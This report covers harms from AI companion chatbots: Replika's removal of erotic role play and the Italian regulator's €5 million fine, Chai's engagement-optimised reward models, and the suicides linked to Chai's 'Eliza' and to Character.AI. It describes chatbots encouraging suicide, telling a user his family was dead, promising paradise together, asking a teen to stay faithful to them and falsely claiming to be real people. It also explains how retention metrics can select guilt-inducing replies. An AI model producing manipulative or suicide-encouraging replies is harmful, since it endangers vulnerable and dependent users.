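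The order did not require Luka to end erotic role play between adults and their characters, or to change anything outside Italy. Luka complied by blocking access from Italy, but it also removed erotic role play for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order. The timing makes that likely, though Luka was also facing press reports about sexually aggressive characters.

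### The removal and the partial restoration

Users learned of the change when they started a sexual scene and their character replied with a phrase such as "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who had been in a relationship with his character, Lily Rose, for three years and had "married" her in the app. In early February, Lily Rose began to rebuff him.

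Luka did not announce the change in advance. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group said the company had confirmed that it no longer allowed erotic chat, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*. Until then, users did not know whether they were seeing a fault, a temporary filter or a permanent policy. Some subscribers reported getting refunds. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reported that Kuyda eventually confirmed that Luka had added new filters, citing ethical and safety concerns. Users said the filters sometimes blocked affectionate conversations that were not erotic.

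Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and some said they were "in crisis". Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. One user quoted by The Decoder said Replika had taught them to let themselves be vulnerable again, and that Luka had destroyed this.

On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. New users would not get erotic content. She wrote that users had all told the company a similar story: "your Replika changed, its personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship". She acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many of them, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

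A week later, Luka described the same policy to the Italian authority as a safety measure, writing that it had restricted sexual conversations to people who were already active on 1 February. Both descriptions were correct, but the cut-off date was a poor way to protect children, because the older accounts dated from when, according to the authority's findings, Replika had no age check. Luka's main safeguard for these accounts was requiring payment for adult content.

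### From the order to the fine

In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend its block if Luka met six conditions. They included an updated privacy policy, a way to report inappropriate replies, an age gate (a screen that asks for a date of birth) and a "cooling-off period" to stop a rejected child from immediately trying again with a different date. Luka said in July that it had met all six. It planned to offer a free version in Italy and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content.

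The investigation continued, and Garante privacy issued its findings in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). According to its 19 May press release, *AI* (2025), the fine was €5 million.

The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data when the order took effect on 2 February 2023. The privacy policy mentioned consent and the provision of the service only in general terms, and gave no basis for using people's data to develop the language model. The authority also found the policy inadequate in other ways, including that it was available only in English and did not say how long Luka kept the data.

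Luka said its mobile app had blocked people under 18 even before the order, but the authority found that Replika had no age verification on the date of the order, either at registration or during use. The authority sent Luka formal charges in February 2024, and Luka did not respond. The authority dropped one charge, about children's consent, because Luka did not offer the service to minors.

Replika's age checks were still faulty in April 2025. A child could register with a false date of birth, change it to the real one later and keep using the app. Someone who failed the age check could try again in a private browser window with another email address. The software asked people to confirm their age only when they said outright that they were under 18. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained its model.

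An appeal was pending when the authority published the decision. One possible issue in the appeal is whether Italy had the right to decide the case. Luka had told the authority that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The authority rejected this claim because Luka supplied no company name, address or documents.

In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that the same authority had imposed on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reported that the judgment was based almost entirely on one procedural point and had significant implications for cross-border cases. The judgment does not decide Luka's appeal.

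The Italian case concerned personal data and the protection of minors. The authority made no finding about the adults who had lost a companion.

### How users' posts changed

De Freitas and colleagues studied those adults using a survey, an analysis of Reddit posts and several experiments. For the Reddit analysis, they downloaded all archived posts from January and February 2023 in forums with "replika" in their names. They found 12,793 posts by 3,784 users, with 3,072 posts from before the removal and 9,721 from after it.

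After the removal, the average number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374. The share that software classified as negative in tone rose from about a quarter (23 posts a day) to 38% (141 a day). The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the change.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. To check whether the sadness was about Replika, the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the loss of the Replika altogether.

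These figures are good evidence that the removal upset forum users. But the researchers measured what people wrote, not their health, and press coverage may have drawn new people to the forums. The researchers say this part of their work cannot establish causation.

### How losing a Replika compared with other losses

In another part of the study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 people from Replika forums to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. On average, they rated their Replika above a close friend and everything else except a close family member.

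The researchers then recruited 120 users with Kuyda's help and asked them to imagine losing each of seven things forever. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each loss. They gave a pet 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. Replika also scored higher than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character.

The survey asked about disappointment separately, and users expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (75 for both), although they expected to grieve more for Replika. The survey didn't include the death of a person, so it doesn't support claims that losing a chatbot is as bad as a bereavement. The participants were also committed users predicting their own feelings, which people often do poorly.

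### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute users' grief to identity discontinuity, the perception that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory, including when a relative has a neurodegenerative disease. A Replika kept its name and appearance after the update, but to many users it no longer behaved like the character they knew.

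Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper about companion robots, describes three kinds of cue that people use to judge whether a companion is still the same individual: how they recognise it, what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to them. A pet name or a private joke belongs to the last kind. Ru proposes that people weight these cues differently, so a small technical change could matter a great deal if it affected a cue the user weighted heavily. A large technical change may also matter little if it leaves those cues intact. Luka had replaced Replika's underlying language model more than once before 2023, and many users still considered their character the same individual.

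To test the idea, De Freitas and colleagues asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update. They randomly assigned each person one version of the scenario and measured how much that person would mourn the original companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 users) | The companion stays the same | 8 |
| | It stays the same, and users may return to the old version | 16 |
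| | It turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| | It turns cold, and users may return to the old version | 39 |
| Second (302 users) | The companion stays the same | 14 |
| | It understands language better | 21 |
| | It talks with over 8,000 other users and loves over 600 of them | 40 |

The random assignment means the imagined changes caused the higher scores. An update can hurt users even when it makes the software more capable. Participants agreed that a companion able to love hundreds of people at once was technically better, but they still mourned the old one.

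The experiments give weaker evidence about why people mourned. Those who felt more strongly that the companion had become someone else also reported more mourning, but they answered both sets of questions on the same page. Coldness might hurt users simply because it feels like rejection, even if they think the companion is the same individual. The second experiment gives some support for this explanation. Better language skills raised the score for identity discontinuity from 18 to 46, but raised mourning only from 14 to 21. People seem able to accept considerable changes in a companion as long as they do not damage the relationship.

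### What users had confided, and the "post-update blues"

Later posts suggest that the distress continued after the restoration. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts from r/Replika and their 4,401 comments. They collected the posts in May 2024, choosing the most popular from 2023 and recent ones from 2024.

Users told their Replikas about their daily lives, their mental health and their sexual preferences. One person shared every detail of the day and was pleased that their Replika wrote it up in her diary each night. Another wanted to connect Replika to their calendar and health app. Few discussions were explicitly about privacy. In some of these, people worried that Luka might sell their data or that someone might use their sexual role play against them.

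Users had no way to check such fears themselves, but the Italian regulator could demand answers from Luka. The company told the regulator that it did not use conversations for advertising and shared them only with essential service providers. It also said it improved its model with users' reactions to messages and short snippets of their conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. The privacy policy in force in February 2023 had not explained this use of data separately from its use in running the chat.

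Most of the harm Henriksen and colleagues found came from updates, after which characters forgot names, turned hostile or announced that the relationship was over. Users called this "post-update blues", and some called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". Some were still bitter about the removal of erotic role play in February 2023. People who had confided a great deal in their Replika were especially hurt when an update made it forget or misstate what they had told it.

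The sample favoured popular posts, and the researchers knew nothing about the users' age or circumstances. They divided the posts between two people and checked their agreement on only four posts. They also reworded the quotations to protect users' privacy.

### Whether Luka could have avoided the harm

Luka had good reasons to act quickly. Hundreds of reviewers had complained of unwanted sexual advances, and some said they were minors. A regulator had just threatened a large fine, and others could have followed. Apple and Google could also have removed the app from their stores, which would have hurt every user, including those who only wanted a friend. Luka made this point on Reddit when defending a later ban on nude images, noting that both stores had just taken down a competitor, Chai. If children were receiving sexual messages, giving adults a month's notice would have let those messages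 continue for another month.

Luka also had a right to change its product. Subscribers paid for access to a service, and few people would want a law forcing a company to keep producing erotic content. Luka partly reversed its decision within seven weeks, and some customers said they had received refunds.

But Luka could have protected children and still treated its adult users better. It had already blocked access from Italy, so the order did not force it to remove the feature elsewhere. It could have explained the change on the day it happened without leaving any child exposed for longer. Instead, users who believed that a partner had rejected them waited about a week to learn, through a Facebook group, that the change was the company's decision. A narrower filter would have left ordinary affection alone. Luka could also have offered existing users in February the choice it gave them in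 March, ideally with an age check.

Some evidence suggests that these measures help. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, the option to go back lowered mourning from 51 to 39. People whose companion had not changed scored only 8, so the option removed little more than a quarter of the increase. Luka could probably have spared its users some distress by handling the change better, but much of the distress came from the change itself. Whether that part was acceptable depends on how much the removal protected minors.

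### Soulmate and GPT-4o

Henriksen and colleagues found that some Replika users responded to the restrictions by recreating their character on other apps. One of these was Soulmate, whose developer shut it down later in 2023. Banks collected written answers from 58 Soulmate users around the time of the closure, in a study that Do and colleagues summarise. Most found the loss emotionally and technically complicated, and many described it as a death, some of them literally. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that users who saw the companion as a persona that could exist elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it belonged to the app grieved for something they could not get back. Replika users could at least campaign for Luka to restore the old version, but Soulmate's users had no such hope once the service had closed.

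The withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows that the problem isn't limited to companion apps. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, a motive that was much less prominent in the Replika protests. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. But the posts came from only 381 accounts and can show only an association, not a cause. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February,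 and the protests resumed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", but, as its title indicates, its tests did not support that complaint. Users may therefore miss a model's manner even when its replacement is no less empathetic.

To find a common pattern in such cases, Do and colleagues listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including eight closures of a whole service. For 19 of the disruptions, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption. The reactions were worse when the change took away what had sustained users'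 relationships with the chatbot, and when the company gave little help with the transition, such as a data export or temporary access to the old version.

The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary updates because, apart from closures and other complete losses of access, the researchers included an event only if users had reacted badly to it. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether people recovered. But before making a change, an operator can assess all the risk factors that Do and colleagues propose, which also include users' vulnerability and poor communication.

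## Chai: a chatbot trained to keep people talking

Luka removed erotic role play in a single decision, and users noticed within days. An operator can also change its characters' replies gradually, by training its software on how users respond, so that there is no single day on which users would notice a change. Chai Research was doing this by early 2023. Its app, Chai, hosts thousands of characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and users can add their own. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the company's method step by step. They considered engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot.

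### From users' behaviour to the reply on the screen

The chatbot was GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI. Irvine and colleagues trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. To make it even more engaging, they needed examples of replies that had and had not kept people interested. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they used what Chai's customers did in the app.

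The main signal was whether the user kept writing. The researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. If that number was one, only the last reply in a conversation counted as unengaging, and if it was two, the last two replies did. A second signal was whether the user pressed a button to ask for a different reply, which suggests they disliked the first. The app also asked users for a star rating on 5% of replies.

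The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels. It was a version of GPT-2, much smaller than the chatbot, and in the largest test it learned from 24 million replies, each with the conversation that led up to it. The reward model estimates the probability that a new reply would be labeled engaging: R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h), where r is the reply, h is the recent conversation, and y is 1 for an engaging reply and 0 otherwise.

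When a user sends a message, the chatbot generates several candidate replies, and the app shows only the one that the reward model scores highest. Chai used four candidates by default. Using 16 made conversations about 14% longer but quadrupled the computation needed for each reply. When the researchers deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Finally, the researchers ran A/B tests for at least 12 hours to compare conversation lengths with and without a reward model. If a reward model beat the previous best, they tested it for 30 days on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group.

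The conversations were valuable to the company as training material. Training on ten times as many examples raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, while using a reward model ten times as large raised it by only 5. Irvine and colleagues also wrote that they had published the conversations as 50 million anonymised excerpts for other developers to use, but did not mention asking the users.

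### Longer conversations and returning users

Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who use the app on the 30th day after their first conversation. One 30-day test compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, against a chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Day-30 retention |
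|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative gains, and Irvine and colleagues did not publish the share of users who came back without a reward model. If 10 in 100 users came back without one, a 30% gain would mean that 13 in 100 came back with one.

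The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest improvement in retention. More users returned when the chatbot avoided replies that users rejected than when it prolonged the conversation, which suggests that part of the gain in retention came from better replies rather than from making it harder to leave.

Some of the paper's other figures should be read with caution. Its summary mentioned conversations "up to 70%" longer, but the highest gain in its results was 54%, which included the effect of switching to a better chatbot. The text still had blanks in place of some numbers. It also described an app with "millions of daily users", although the company later said it had 800,000 in January 2024.

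The averages also exclude every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long conversations can skew an average. On 25 October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. People who depend on a character are probably more common in these very long conversations, so the measure probably left out the users most likely to be harmed by longer conversations.

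### How a clinging reply can win

Suppose a user writes that they are about to ring their sister, whom they haven't spoken to in weeks. To choose a reply, the chatbot generates four candidates, and the reward model predicts how likely the user is to keep talking after each.

| Candidate reply (invented) | Predicted chance that the user continues |
|---|---|
| "Have a lovely talk with her." | 31% |
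| "Good idea. You can tell me about it tomorrow." | 36% |
| "What is she like? You hardly ever mention her." | 52% |
| "Oh. I thought tonight was just for us." | 64% |

The app sends the fourth reply because the reward model learned that users often answered when a character sounded hurt. No one at the company wrote a rule favouring guilt, and perhaps no one there ever sees this message. The model would have learned the same pattern whether users answered out of affection, worry or irritation.

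Selection can also make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's replies are clinging, and that the reward model always scores those replies highest. If the system picks the best of four candidates, about 19% of the replies a user sees would be clinging (1 − 0.95⁴). With 16 candidates, 56% would be. A real reward model would be less consistent, and many users would ask for a different reply if a character sulked. But if a user feels guilty enough to answer, the reply counts as a success on both signals, because the user continued the conversation and did not ask for a different reply.

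Neither signal measures whether the user is better off. A user who cheers up and leaves to meet friends produces fewer positive labels than one who stays until three in the morning because the character seems upset.

The process also favours replies that are funny, attentive or well written, and these may account for most of the gain. Irvine and colleagues did not describe which kinds of reply the process tended to select. Other researchers later tested several apps, including Chai, for messages that discourage users from leaving.

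### Later work at Chai and Meta

Chai kept retention as its main target. In *Strategic Round II*, a timeline for investors, the company credited its reward model with "a huge boost" in day-30 retention. By June 2026 it had moved on to reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies more often, instead of only choosing among its replies. According to Simplify's *Chai Research*, the company reported that this raised day-30 retention by 4% and that Chai was serving about a billion messages a day.

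*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which the software picked one of three language models at random to write each of a character's replies. Each model continued from whatever the others had written. In a 30-day A/B test, this mixture kept more users than GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model, and its users spent more time in the app. Replika users had grieved when an update changed their character's manner, but a changing model may matter little to people if it has been part of the character from the start.

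Lu and colleagues acknowledged that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". They added the average time each user spent in the app, which is also a measure of engagement. In an undated funding announcement, CHAI listed a rise in the average session from 60 to 90 minutes among its "significant technical progress", and pointed out that this was more than YouTube or Instagram.

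Meta has used a similar process on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in Meta's measure of how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in its measure of how deeply they engaged with them.

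Meta also built a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. It found such signals unreliable and used this one only to help choose training examples. Its main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. Unlike Chai's automatic labels, this method gives people a chance to reject a manipulative message. But Meta asked the annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, and judged each new version by engagement. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether users are becoming dependent.

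### The death of a Belgian user

*Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), published by the Belgian newspaper La Libre on 28 March 2023, gives a widow's account of her husband's suicide. The newspaper called the couple Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children. Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher. About two years earlier he had become very anxious about climate change. He read about it obsessively, withdrew from his family and became deeply religious. He came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent a disaster. During a difficult period long before he discovered the chatbot, Claire had persuaded him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty sent him home without treatment.

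Six weeks before his death, Pierre began talking to a Chai character called Eliza. Claire paid little attention at first, although he was typing more and more. She later compared Eliza to a drug he took refuge in morning and evening and could no longer do without. The family found and read the conversations on his computer and phone only after he had died.

La Libre's journalist also read the conversations, and reported that the chatbot almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it wrote that they were dead. It also wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her", and promised that the two of them would live together in paradise. Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. In the last exchange, which the newspaper printed, the chatbot asked whether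 he still wanted to join it, and he said he did. According to La Libre, the chatbot did nothing to stop him.

Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive if not for Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had occasionally seen agreed. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the case "a grave precedent".

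Journalists at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT had known about the death for weeks and had decided not to interview Claire. One of them, Verheyden (2023), explained the decision in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* VRT had asked whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, might have been psychotic or was taking medication that affects behaviour. The expert acting for the family rejected these questions as intrusive and sensational. Verheyden thought a direct link between the conversations and the death was hard to prove, especially since La Libre had published only a very small part of the six weeks of chats. Verheyden also thought the published excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre.

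Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics and put La Libre in touch with Claire, also read the conversations. Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, reports her view that the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word "suicide" came up. She also suspected that a person had been toying with him through Eliza, partly because some replies included exclamations like "Oh, God no…". But a model with extra training on novels would produce such phrases without a person writing them.

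### What journalists found in the app

After the death became known, the newspaper De Standaard tested Chai and reported the results in *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). Its reporter created a character called Shirley and posed as someone with depression. Shirley tried to cheer the reporter up a few times, but later encouraged suicide. The app displayed no helpline or other warning, and it repeatedly encouraged the reporter to pay €14 a month, since free users could send only 70 messages a day.

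De Standaard sent a screenshot of the conversation to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders. He answered that the chatbots "are meant as friends" and that the company had never intended to hurt anyone. A few days later, he sent the newspaper a screenshot of a new notice directing users who mentioned suicide to a support organisation.

Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) describes a test of the app after this change. William Beauchamp, another founder, said the team had "worked around the clock" on it since hearing about the death. The app was meant to show a helpful text under the character's reply, as social networks do under posts, but the company had not made sure that the chatbot itself would avoid dangerous replies. When Vice's reporter explicitly asked a character for help with suicide, it still gave dangerous information.

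The behaviour was easy to produce, since two newsrooms found it independently, but a few test conversations cannot show how often real users received such messages. Chai was able to add a basic safeguard within days once journalists asked.

### Whether the training caused Eliza's replies

Nobody has shown that training for engagement caused the replies Pierre received, but the suspicion is reasonable because agreement and declarations of love are plausible ways to keep a lonely person writing. Rialan also told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Rialan was describing the product as a whole, not any message to Pierre.

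The dates don't establish whether Pierre received replies chosen by a reward model. He had died a few weeks before La Libre published its article, so his conversations with Eliza probably began in January or early February 2023. CHAI says it released its reward model with four candidates in March, so that model may have reached him only at the end, or not at all. But Irvine and colleagues had finished a 30-day test by March, so some users had been receiving replies chosen by a reward model earlier in the year. Pierre might have been one of them, and the company's records should show whether he was.

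Other explanations are at least as plausible. Extra training on novels exposes a model to many scenes of jealousy, sacrifice and lovers reunited after death. Pierre's messages about religion and the end of the world probably also shaped the replies. The character's description may have mattered too. Vice found that Chai's default character and several user-created ones were named Eliza, and La Libre did not identify which one Pierre had used.

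Chai could have investigated whether its training made dangerous replies to Pierre more likely. The company stores every conversation so that it can trace the cause of undesirable behaviour, according to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). With Pierre's chat log, its engineers could have generated new candidate replies at each point in the conversation and checked whether the reward model favoured the more dangerous ones. This would not have revealed what caused his death.

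The rule based on further messages would have counted nearly every reply he received as engaging, because he kept answering. If Chai later used his chats as training data, they would have served mostly as examples of successful replies.

### Testing Chai's defence

Chai's researchers and founders defend the method by arguing that people are free to close the app, so if they return after a month, they probably value it. Beauchamp told Vice that the company was trying to minimise harm and "maximize what users get from the app", and that some users loved their character enough to want to marry it. The finding that fewer rejected replies brought more users back supports this argument, as do the Replika users who said their character helped them through a bad time. It would also be condescending to assume that millions of people cannot judge what they enjoy.

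But users may return because they are dependent on the chatbot, so retention is weak evidence that it benefits them. An operator that judges its chatbot by retention alone counts emotionally dependent users as successes, along with satisfied regulars, and users who leave because they are no longer lonely as losses, along with bored customers.

The company also argued that safety and retention go together. It tested this in April 2023. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) compared five versions of the chatbot, some of which had learned from replies that users had rewritten. An automatic classifier scored safety by estimating how likely a reply was to be safe.

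| Version | Safety score | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | Baseline |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' rewritten replies, without the unsafe ones | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all the rewritten replies instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a safety filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the company's argument because they differ only in the filter, and retention was about 5% higher with it. But Lu and colleagues gave no group sizes or margins of error. If their margins were as wide as those of Irvine and colleagues, the difference could be due to chance.

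By contrast, the third and fourth rows show that when the researchers left the unsafe rewritten replies in the training data, the chatbot became less safe and kept more users. Lu and colleagues called the increase in retention "discouraging". Safety and retention can therefore conflict, and a company that optimises only for retention would choose the less safe training data.

A larger problem is the narrow definition of safety. The tool that selected the training data looked for hateful, sexual and violent text, but Lu and colleagues did not list self-harm among its categories. The classifier behind the safety score was trained to detect toxic language, so a gentle promise to be together in paradise would probably pass as safe.

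The safety framework of June 2023 did cover self-harm, but its measure was even cruder. It reports the share of words in a day's conversations that appear in a dictionary of words about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and the company concluded from this that its model was safe to release. By that measure, a character that urges a user to seek help for suicidal thoughts could score worse than one that invites the user to join it in heaven. The measure also can't reveal rare disasters. Chai handled about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, so a 10,000-word conversation with someone in danger would make up only 0.001% of the day's words.

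The framework also included more useful measures. Before releasing a new character, Chai tested it on thousands of stored conversations and rejected it if an automatic check found its replies unsafe. Staff also reviewed conversations periodically. But the paper, which appeared less than three months after the news of Pierre's death, did not mention him or report how often characters responded badly to suicidal users.

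Chai has since grown into a business with over $100 million in annual revenue and about 15 staff, according to CHAI (2026). In July 2026 Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store, and Beauchamp called its latest version the safest the company had released.

Chai could test its defence properly with the tools it already has. Knox and colleagues consider users harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Chai's A/B tests compare differently designed versions on thousands of randomly chosen people. The app already asks users to rate replies, so it could also ask both groups after 30 days how they are sleeping, how lonely they feel and whether they wish they used it less. None of the company's four papers from 2023 and 2024 reports answers to such questions.

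## The Character.AI lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied Replika). Unlike the newspaper to which Pierre's widow took his conversations with Eliza, the court could make the operator hand over records. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia described the case as the first US wrongful death lawsuit against an AI company over a suicide.

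### What Garcia alleged

The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises the allegations in Garcia's amended complaint. The judge accepted them as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

Sewell installed Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked to several characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen that he called Dany. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left his school basketball team. He began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

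Sewell's mental health and schoolwork continued to decline, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and wrote to Dany that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right now, it replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

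The complaint contains a clear example of role-taking. In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a single day without Dany, and that when they were apart both of them "get really depressed and go crazy". The character had also asked him to stay faithful to it and to ignore other women's romantic interest, which appears to be manipulation. Other conversations were sexual.

But one of Sewell's messages suggests that the character had also asked him not to harm himself. He wrote "I won't. Just for you, Dany", promised to keep living, and asked the character not to hurt itself either. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika had similarly both encouraged him and told him to live.

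The last exchange is also ambiguous, because neither side mentioned suicide. A person who remembered Sewell's earlier messages might well have understood what "come home" meant. But the software may not have sent those messages to the model along with the final ones. The company's records could show whether it did.

### The design features and the defences

Garcia blamed Sewell's death on how the company designed the app. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm" to seem nervous, and many insisted that they were real people when users asked. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Users could write a character's description, but according to the complaint, the replies depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company could not blame only whoever created the character.

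The complaint also used the founders' history to argue that they knew the risks. Shazeer and De Freitas had helped build LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google. In 2021 they asked Google to release it publicly, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI the next year. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its technology and rehired both founders.

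Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make it liable. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims against media companies, even where speech had allegedly led a child to suicide. The company added that an order changing the chatbots would violate its users' right to receive speech. According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, it compared its chatbots' replies to music, games and online forums.

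This argument is a serious one, because publishers would avoid dark subjects if bereaved parents could sue over the ideas in a song or a novel, and some teenagers find comfort in works about those subjects. But a novel is the same for every reader, while Character.AI's software exchanged private messages with one boy for ten months and adapted its replies to what he had just typed.

The defendants also said that Character.AI was not a product. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while a negligence claim requires proof that the defendant did not.

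### The order of May 2025

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the one for wrongful death. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). At this stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

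Conway held that the app could count as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also held that Garcia had properly alleged that the companies had a duty to reduce the risk of harm.

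Suppose an app never checks a child's age, and one of its characters tells the child that life is meaningless. A jury could treat the missing age check as a defect in the app, but the character's statement is an idea, so it would fall outside the product claim. This distinction is harder to draw when the alleged defect is a model trained to sound human, because users encounter that design only through the words the model produces.

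Conway let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that Garcia alleged the app was built using Google's architecture, intellectual property and technology. Google still denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

The order decided less about free speech than some reports suggested. Courthouse News wrote that Conway had said the company's language models "are not speech", but in the passage it quoted, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The Free Speech Center at MTSU included her qualification "at this stage" and reported that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots'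 output. According to MLex, she left the question to be settled with evidence later in the case.

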